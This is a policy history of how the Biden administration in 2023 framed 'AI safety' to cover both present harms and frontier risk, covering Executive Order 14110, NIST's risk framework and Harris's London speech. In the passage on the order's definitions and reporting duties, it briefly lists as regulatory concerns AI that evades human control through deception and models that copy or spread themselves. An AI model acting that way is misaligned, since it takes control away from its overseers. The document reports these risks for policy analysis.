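# The 2023 US Attempt to Define AI Safety as Covering Both Present Harms and Frontier Risk

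## What "AI safety" meant in 2023 and who disputed it

In the autumn of 2023, US President Joe Biden's administration argued that "AI safety" covers two groups of problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, privacy violations, fraud and abusive fake images. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass harm, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Vice President Kamala Harris made the case for treating them together in a speech in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. On the day of the speech, the administration also announced a US AI Safety Institute. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, cancelled the order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's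 name.

Harris's claim, called the full-spectrum framing here, was partly about what "AI safety" meant. In early 2023 the term usually referred to the field concerned with catastrophic risk. People who studied discrimination or surveillance tended to say "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", and some of them distrusted the term "AI safety". The choice mattered in practice because a government setting up a safety institute has to decide whom to hire and what they will test.

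### Two kinds of harm and the people who studied them

In June 2023, members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) cited inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare as an example of present harm. A hospital might, for instance, use software to choose which patients get extra care. If the software was trained on records from a health system that had long given one group less treatment, it may score that group's patients as needing less care than equally sick patients from other groups, so that some of them go without the extra care.

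In a standard example of catastrophic risk, researchers showed in 2022 that an AI model for finding medicines could instead design novel biochemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, cited the result in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The model produced only designs, and someone would still have had to make the substances. Unlike the hospital software, whose victims an investigator can find and count, the weapons case has had no victims so far, and the argument for acting on it rests on what could happen as models improve and more people can use them.

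Two research communities had grown up around these problems. The first consisted of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who audited systems already in use. Its main conference was FAccT, and it had allies in civil rights groups and in research organisations such as Data & Society, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The second centred on organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, some university laboratories, and safety teams inside the companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Its members relied more than the first group on tests of new models and on arguments about where the technology was heading.

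### The pause letter, the reply and the extinction statement

The quarrel between them reached newspaper readers with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if they would not. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The institute asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It also called for measures not necessarily related to such minds, including new regulators, watermarks on synthetic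 media, audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

To support its opening claim about profound risks, the institute cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic parrot" is the paper's term for a language model, which strings words together from patterns in its training data without understanding them. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation.

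In their response of 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarking, but objected that the letter did not address harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data for the profit of a few companies, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the very distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

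They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", which they argued leads people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too readily and shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Companies, they argued, should therefore have to document and disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their systems produce. They wanted the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken, to have a say. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms are real and present, and that they follow from the acts of people and corporations.

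Their charge that the institute addressed none of the ongoing harms is slightly overstated, since the institute did raise propaganda and job losses. But it treated both as future problems, and it did not mention the artists or the workers who filter disturbing output. Mitchell stated the complaint most sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

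The Future of Life Institute denied the charge. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserve serious attention. In its published answers to critics, the institute listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among the harms of AI "of any capacity", and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. It also acknowledged that the letter assumed AI able to match the best humans at almost any task is possible and may come sooner than many expect. The institute granted that this assumption might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly told Reuters that it is sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

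On 30 May, Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same level of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would help them do so. This reflected the second community's complaint that others treated its worry as science fiction and would wait for proof until it was too late. Hendrycks compared AI with pandemics, which few members of the public thought about before COVID-19. The press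 release also called it crucial to deal with harms that people already feel, but the signed statement does not mention them.

To critics, the company signatures confirmed a suspicion that talk of future harms lets industry figures postpone accountability. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, had made that argument to The Verge after a Senate hearing that month. She also doubted the licences that several speakers at the hearing proposed, because a company could meet the formal requirements, announce that it had a licence and carry on, with no real liability when its system went wrong.

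In June, FAccT's executive committee and members answered with a statement calling on policymakers to use the tools that research on fairness and accountability had already produced. VentureBeat counted more than 150 early signatures, including those of two former White House advisers, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

Much of the disagreement was about whether public attention is scarce. If it is, hearings about extinction take time away from addressing discrimination in lending or healthcare. But if concern about one danger makes legislators more willing to act on the other, the two campaigns help each other. Neither side offered much evidence on this in their 2023 exchanges. They also disagreed about whom to regulate. A pause would apply to the few companies training the largest models, while duties to disclose and to pay for damage would apply to anyone who sells or uses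 an automated system, including the hospital in the example above.

The camps overlapped. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, objected to how the institute used it, but had argued that present-day AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. Nelson brought together the Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group*, whose members included Hendrycks and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn as well as Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of algorithms. They agreed that present harms and neglected future risks both needed urgent attention.

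By October 2023 Congress was hearing both messages. On 17 October Human Rights Watch (2023), in *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights*, joined 86 other organisations in asking legislators to focus on the current effects of AI. Eight days later Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, released a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). It rejected the "false choice" between today's harms and tomorrow's, and proposed federal licences to reduce the "full spectrum of risks". Independent evaluators would test for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The full-spectrum idea was therefore circulating, in almost the same words, a week before Harris spoke.

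### The Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework

The US government had its own vocabulary by then, most of which predated the dispute. On 4 October 2022, after a year of public consultation, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Digital Watch's *US White House publishes Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* summarizes its five principles for automated systems that could significantly affect people's rights or access to services. People should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems, algorithmic discrimination and abuse of their data. They should also know when an automated system is in use, get an explanation, and be able to turn to a human instead.

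The principles are not binding. MeriTalk reported that Nelson, then a deputy director of the office, said at the launch that poorly designed algorithms too often track communities and limit their opportunities, and that Americans should demand better. According to the National Law Review, "safe" in the first principle means consulting the relevant communities and experts, testing before deployment, reducing the risks that developers find, and monitoring afterwards. People worried about catastrophic risk later made testing before deployment their central demand, but the principles are about the rights and wellbeing of people who encounter these systems in ordinary life.

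The second document came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published in January of that year, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST wrote it because Congress had told it to, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The guide sorts an organisation's work into four functions. "Govern" is about setting up responsibilities and a culture of care, "map" about finding the risks in a given context, "measure" about assessing them, and "manage" about acting on the results. Risk here combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The aim is trustworthy AI, which for NIST has seven traits:

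| Trait | Meaning in the framework |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job accurately and keeps doing it |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades gracefully and recovers |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
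| Explainable and interpretable | Users can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation looks for harmful bias and discrimination and reduces them |

NIST lists safety as one of seven traits of trustworthy AI and treats it in a fairly traditional way, taking the definition from an international technical standard and advising developers to learn from transport and healthcare. Discrimination comes under fairness, and privacy has its own entry. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST adds that bias can arise without any prejudice or intent to discriminate, as in the hospital example. In January 2023, the umbrella term was therefore "trustworthy". Ten months later, the administration began using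 "safety", the name of one of the seven traits, as the umbrella term instead.

The framework briefly mentions catastrophic risk alongside present harms. NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system when its risk is unacceptable, such as when severe harms are already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so each organisation decides for itself where no law or sector rule settles the matter.

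On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. They promised to test new models before release, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as assisting with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and research bias and privacy. The list addressed concerns of both communities, but the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. This left out the ordinary scoring software that FAccT researchers had been auditing for years. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

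### What NIST and a president can do

NIST cannot fix that gap by itself, because it is not a regulator and cannot fine a company, ban a product or force a developer to hand over a model. Its influence comes from measurements and guides that others find useful enough to adopt, or that a legislature or another agency writes into binding rules. In slides for *A USAISI Workshop*, held soon after the founding of the US AI Safety Institute, NIST staff gave the example of the Genome in a Bottle consortium. It supplies thoroughly characterised human genomes so that laboratories can check their results against a common reference. NIST hoped to do something similar for AI through shared tests, guidelines and test environments, but in its framework it named the lack of agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk as a challenge.

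An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It is quick because it needs no vote in Congress, but the president can use only powers that the Constitution or existing law already provides. An order cannot create a new offence or appropriate money, and it reaches private companies only where an existing statute gives the government authority over them. The next president can cancel it immediately. The instruction to NIST to write the risk framework was harder to undo because it came from an Act of Congress, which only Congress can repeal.

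Britain had called an international AI Safety Summit, focused on frontier AI, for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. The White House announced that Harris would attend after giving a policy speech in London. In its notice of the trip, the White House listed human rights, civil rights, labor rights, consumer rights and privacy among the causes Harris would advocate, but did not mention frontier models.

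## Executive Order 14110 of October 2023

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Vice President Harris spoke before him at the signing and described a duty to protect the public from potential harm while making sure that everyone can enjoy the benefits of AI (Biden, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* calls it the longest executive order in history, at 110 pages. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, congressional analysts Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies.

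### One purpose, separate chapters

In Section 1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave a single list of dangers, warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, push workers out of jobs, stifle competition and pose risks to national security. Section 2 sets out eight principles that begin to separate these dangers. The first is that AI must be "safe and secure", and the pressing risks listed under it are in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security. Civil rights, consumer protection and privacy each have their own principle.

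The operative parts follow the same plan. Section 4, on "safety and security", covers testing, reports from the developers of the largest models, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and biological weapons. Section 7 covers civil rights, section 8 covers consumers, patients, passengers and students, and section 9 covers privacy. Other sections cover competition, workers, the government's own use of AI and foreign policy. Biden therefore addressed both present harms and catastrophic risk in the order but used the word "safety" mostly for catastrophic risk. Harris used the word more broadly in London two days later.

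Biden's order gave present harms as much space as frontier risk. *EO on AI*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists the order's tasks by agency and deadline. It has 28 entries for section 4 and 27 for sections 7, 8 and 9 together, but it leaves out one task in section 8, the health department's AI safety program. Adding that task makes the two totals equal. The two groups of tasks differed much more in what they required of anyone outside the government.

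### Where the division breaks down

The order treats a present harm as a matter of safety in three places. One is section 4.5, which covers synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that algorithms have made or substantially altered. Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 240 days to report on ways to trace where content comes from, label it and detect fakes. The report also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people who have not consented. Many such images already exist and their victims are individuals, so this part of the safety chapter addresses a present harm.

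Section 4.5 does not require any company to label anything. After the report, the Commerce Secretary had 180 days to write guidance on the available tools. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own content. A year after the signing, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) still listed action against AI-generated sexual abuse images under "safety and security".

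The order's definition of red-teaming also covers both present harms and frontier risk. It defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, usually by dedicated teams who attack it, and the first flaws it lists are "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Under this definition, a tester who showed that a chatbot gave women worse job advice would be red-teaming, and so would one who got it to explain how to culture a pathogen.

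This had little immediate effect on what companies had to report. Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. Discrimination was not on the list, though NIST could have added it later, since the reports were eventually to follow its guidance.

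The health department's program goes furthest in treating present harms as a safety problem. Section 8(b)(iv) gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services a year to set up an "AI safety program" with voluntary, government-listed Patient Safety Organizations. The program was to agree on ways to identify clinical errors that result from AI, and to write specifications for a central record of incidents that harm patients, "including through bias or discrimination". Staff would then analyse the incidents and send recommendations to healthcare providers. At least for this department, safety included protection from unequal treatment, as it did when Harris later used the word.

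The biased hospital software described earlier would still be hard to catch with such a record, because no single score looks like a mistake and the bias shows up only when someone compares equally sick patients from different groups. Biden seems to have anticipated this, because in a separate paragraph he asked the department's new AI task force to plan for monitoring how well systems perform across population groups, using data broken down by group.

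### Which models companies had to report

The reporting duty in section 4.2 applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model", a term the order defines by five features. Such a model

- is trained on broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word, rather than from labels that people have supplied;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
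- can be applied across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

Biden gave three examples of the last feature. The model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or it might evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to block dangerous requests, presumably because users may find ways around them.

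Companies developing these models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), how they protected the training and the weights, and how the model had done in red-team tests. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

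A company cannot easily know before training whether its model will be dangerous, so Biden added a test it could apply in advance. Until the Commerce Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines sat in one data centre, were linked at over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

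A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data, and at 40 percent of full speed the same run would take about 29 days. At full speed, the cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

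*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024) and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It added that the model threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Companies had still sent in reports by then, because the duty to report also applied to planned training and to clusters.

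An algorithm that decides on welfare benefits would fall far below the order's computing threshold. If a state agency trained a scoring model on a million past cases, went through them 100 times, and spent 10,000 operations on each case every time, training would take 10^12 operations, one hundred-trillionth of the threshold. The model would also fail the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since it has far too few parameters and does only one job. A face-recognition system fails the definition too, because its developers train it only on faces and only to match them, and because a wrongful arrest, however serious for the person arrested, is not the kind of national danger the definition describes.

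The one partial exception is that if the agency built its benefits tool on a large general-purpose model, the model's developer might have to report on it. But that report would cover the model's dangerous capabilities and security, and the agency would not have to report anything about the claims it had wrongly refused.

Other sections of the order covered AI used in public benefits, federal agencies and policing. Section 7.2 gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to publish a plan for states and localities that use algorithms in the benefit programs it oversees. The plan was meant to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department had to issue similar guidance for its own programs, including food aid. Section 10.1 required rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The Attorney General had a year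 to write a report on AI in criminal justice, including "police surveillance", but the order set no limit on police use of face recognition.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty in section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry in the interest of national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), he most likely relied on Title VII, which lets the government compel companies to provide information. The legal publication Lawfare contrasts this with Title I, the law's core power of compulsion. So the government could demand test results, but section 4.2 did not allow it to delay or forbid a model's release, however bad the results were. The Congressional Research Service did mention a suggestion by the analyst Michael Klare that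 poor results might still deter large customers such as the Defense Department.

The choice of statute also limited what the reports could be about. In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department had to connect every question to national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment would need these models to stay competitive, that they would need the models to be reliable because an accident with a weapon can kill, that the models would have to withstand cyberattacks, and that the country had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The department kept "discriminatory outputs" in its definition of red-teaming, but it is hard to see how a refused benefits claim would fit any of these four arguments. Biden would have needed a different law to get similar reports on algorithmic discrimination, and he did not cite one that would have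 required them.

Some lawyers and free-market groups doubted that the act reached even this far. Morrison Foerster asked whether the president had the authority to compel the disclosures. The Mercatus Center noted that the order was driven by broad "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination, yet drew its testing and reporting powers from a defence law. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objects that novel uses of the act endanger its legitimate use in real crises, and urges Congress to consider reforms before renewing it. The Commerce Department answered that the act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of whether industry can support national defence. That seems a reasonable basis for asking which companies are building powerful models, but a weaker one for asking whether a model might copy itself.

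### Who had to act, and by when

Biden told some officials that they "shall" act and only "encouraged" others, depending partly on their institution. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president. Biden used the softer wording for these regulators on critical infrastructure as well as civil rights. But they hold much of the power to punish fraud and unfair lending, so the softer wording had more effect on how the order addressed present harms.

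| Subject | Who was to act | Deadline | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | The Commerce Secretary "shall require" them from companies | 90 days | Defense Production Act |
| Foreigners training large models on US cloud services | The Commerce Secretary shall propose rules for cloud companies | 90 days | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Discrimination in tenant screening and housing advertisements | The Housing Secretary shall issue guidance; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is "encouraged" to | 180 days | Existing housing and credit laws |
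| Discrimination in hiring by federal contractors | The Labor Secretary shall publish guidance | 365 days | Existing discrimination law |
| Bias in lending models and home valuations | Two financial regulators are "encouraged to consider" requiring checks | None | Their existing powers over the firms they regulate |
| Fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy generally | Independent regulators are "encouraged" to consider using their powers | None | Whatever powers each already had |

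The order created a new reporting duty for frontier developers but none for landlords or employers, and it directed officials to explain how existing law applied to AI. There is a good argument for this difference, because discrimination in housing and hiring was already illegal, and Biden stressed that using AI does not excuse anyone from the law. No comparable law covered a model that could help design a weapon, so the government had more to add on that risk.

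The argument is weaker in practice, because civil rights law works best when victims know what happened to them. A rental applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used, let alone how it treated other people. The order required frontier developers to send their test results to the government without anyone complaining first, but it did not require this of companies that make tenant-screening software. Private citizens could not use the order to close this gap either, because its last section rules out any right enforceable in court against the government.

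Some binding rules on present harms did follow, under older statutes. The White House listed a health department regulation, based on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, that requires healthcare organisations to identify and reduce discrimination from the AI tools they use in care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Biden could encourage but not direct, approved a rule requiring algorithms used for home valuations to be fair and nondiscriminatory. Unlike the reporting duty, both rules covered ordinary systems already in use.

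### NIST's tasks and the missing institute

NIST received more of the technical work than any other agency. On the day of the signing, the Department of Commerce said its experts would "lead technical work on AI safety for the U.S. government", including standards for frontier models. The table below sorts NIST's main tasks by the harm each mostly concerns. Biden formally gave the last two to the Commerce Secretary, but NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024) includes both in the agency's work.

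| Task | Deadline | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| Guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | 270 days | Mainly catastrophic risk, with discriminatory outputs in the definition |
| Specifications for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days to begin | Catastrophic risk |
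| A companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | 270 days | Both |
| Secure software practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 270 days | Both |
| Test environments, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 270 days | Both |
| Guidelines for judging "differential privacy", a way to share facts about a group while provably limiting what leaks about any member | 365 days | Present harm |
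| Tools to help agencies follow the rules on government use of AI | 90 days after those rules | Mainly present harm |
| Report on synthetic content | 240 days | Mainly present harm |
| Plan for international work on AI standards | 270 days | Both |

The list is fairly balanced, but no item is specifically about discrimination. NIST could address it through the framework's companion, red-teaming or the tools for agencies, but Biden asked for benchmarks in biosecurity and not for a test for discrimination. NIST still read its instructions broadly. When describing its evaluation work, it wrote that tests should go beyond accuracy to reflect AI's "increasing risks and impacts on people and society", and it planned environments for studying how individual users and groups behave.

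The order also applied only as far as Congress provided funds. On the day of the signing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called for adequate funding for the science agencies, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023).

The order does not mention an AI safety institute. The body with the closest name is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a committee of outside experts and officials that advises the Secretary of Homeland Security on critical infrastructure. It had no laboratory and was not meant to test models. The order also set up a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies, and the health department's program has "safety" in its title, but neither resembles the institute that the administration announced two days later. The Department of Commerce did not mention an institute in its statement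 on the signing either. The institute could take over tasks that Biden had given to NIST, but other documents established it and set its remit.

### Reactions

Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the order and asked for more. In *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), Maya Wiley, who led The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of such groups, said that AI had already caused real people real pain. The coalition called for comprehensive legislation. The Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who praised the use of existing civil rights authority against discriminatory AI across the government. Axios credited Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on automated decisions, with laying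 some of the groundwork for the order's civil rights language.

Rights groups' main complaint was about police use of AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the order a meaningful step forward, but said it did too little about harmful uses by law enforcement, such as discriminatory face recognition. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, thought it was unclear whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from police use of AI. The order's text supports these criticisms. Biden asked for a report and recommendations on policing, but imposed a duty with a 90-day deadline on developers of the largest models.

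Industry was divided. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association, called the order an "AI red tape wish list" that would keep new competitors out of the market and greatly expand federal power. But Axios noted that Meta, Google and Amazon, all NetChoice members, also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order. The largest companies had already promised the White House in July to test their models before release, and the reporting duty mostly required them to disclose that work. The objection about new competitors is not very persuasive for section 4.2, because few companies could afford a computing cluster large enough to report. It is more persuasive for the many guidance documents on housing, hiring and healthcare, which a small firm might have to read and follow.

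Republicans threatened to repeal the order. At its first anniversary, Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) predicted that agencies would carry out most of it before a new administration could take office. Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who headed the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios it would make no sense for the election winner to throw away the agencies' work and start again.

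### What agencies completed

Agencies worked quickly. In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that they had finished every task with a 90-day deadline. By 30 October, according to the White House, they had taken more than 100 actions, all on schedule.

These are the administration's own figures, and it counted very different actions as "complete." On safety and security, developers had reported their test results, training plans and computing clusters. The White House science office had finished a framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, and from 2025 scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it. On present harms, the housing and labor departments had issued guidance, the health and agriculture departments had told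 states how to manage algorithms in benefit programs, and the health department had established its AI safety program. The White House did not include the Attorney General's report on criminal justice among the civil rights achievements it highlighted.

Some of the finished work was still provisional. Three weeks before the anniversary, NIST said that its privacy guidelines were an initial draft, with a final version due soon, and that its detailed report on synthetic content was not yet final. Brookings thought the rules for the government's own use of AI were perhaps the order's most consequential product. Those rules came from section 10, outside the "safety and security" chapter.

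The duty on frontier developers was less settled than the count suggested. The Commerce Department met its 90-day deadline two days early, on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register would have made this reporting regular. Every quarter, companies would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and they would answer its questions within 30 days. The department would also have raised the network speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and covered biological models in a separate survey. It accepted comments until 11 October. In mid-November, after Trump had won the election, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*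 (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal.

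## The Vice President's London speech of November 2023

At the US embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November 2023, Harris proposed a wider meaning of "safety" than Biden had used in his order. She spoke for about 15 minutes to around 250 guests from companies, civil society, universities and foreign governments, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). Britain's AI Safety Summit had opened that day at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles away, and Harris was to attend the next day.

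In a background note to reporters, a White House official wrote that many people in the policy debate thought governments and companies should focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The administration agreed that these risks were profound, but Harris would use her time in Britain to press for action on bias, discrimination and disinformation too.

She also announced the new US AI Safety Institute, draft rules for the government's use of AI, the support of 30 other countries for a US declaration on military AI, and a pledge of $200 million by ten foundations, according to the White House summary reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. Harris said the foundations would use the money to protect workers' rights, make AI more transparent, prevent discrimination, support innovation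 in the public interest and help build international rules. She did not name the foundations or say how quickly they would spend the money.

None of those purposes is specifically about weapons or loss of control, so the only money in the package went mainly towards addressing present harms. Because the money was private, a later president could not cancel it, but the government could not direct it either.

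### The argument and its four examples

The transcript, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contains a short argument in three steps:

1. AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, or bioweapons that endanger millions of lives. People call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and they demand global action.
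2. Other threats from AI also demand action. They are harming people now, and to many people they "also feel existential".
3. AI safety must therefore cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to all of humanity to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and vulnerable groups.

In the excerpts reporters received beforehand, the third step was a flat statement of what "we must" do to define AI safety. When Harris gave the speech, she added "I offer", which made it sound more like a proposal to the other governments in London.

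She supported the second step with four examples, asking rhetorically whether each was existential for the person or institution concerned. She gave no names or dates, but real cases resemble her examples, some more closely than others.

Harris's first example was an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. On 14 November 2023, two weeks after the speech, the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth. They alleged that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denied that the tool decides what it covers. The patients had kept their insurance but lost payment for particular care, a slightly different harm from the one Harris described.

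The second was a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images made with AI. In a widely reported case from October 2023, the month before the speech, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had used AI to make fake nude images of them.

The Vice President's third example was a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two daughters, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to security footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. The police also erred by relying on the match.

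The last was a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. Shortly before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. It is hard to know whether the recording changed the result, so the case is clearer evidence of an attempt to deceive voters than of a threat to democracy's survival.

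A column in the British magazine The Spectator, *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), objected that people already do all of these things without AI. Insurers drop older customers by accident, courts imprison innocent people, and disinformation is very old. The objection is fair in that Harris did not compare AI's errors with the human errors it might replace. But it would apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, which also existed before AI. AI matters to both kinds of threat if it makes the harm more common, easier to cause or harder to notice. In its note, the White House claimed only that AI had "exacerbated" harms to society and democracy.

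### Whether the argument needs the word "existential"

The usual definition of existential risk is quite strict. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes it as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A wrongful imprisonment is terrible for a family, but it falls far short of that definition. If Harris meant that the two groups of threats belong together because both are existential, her argument fails because it uses "existential" in two different senses.

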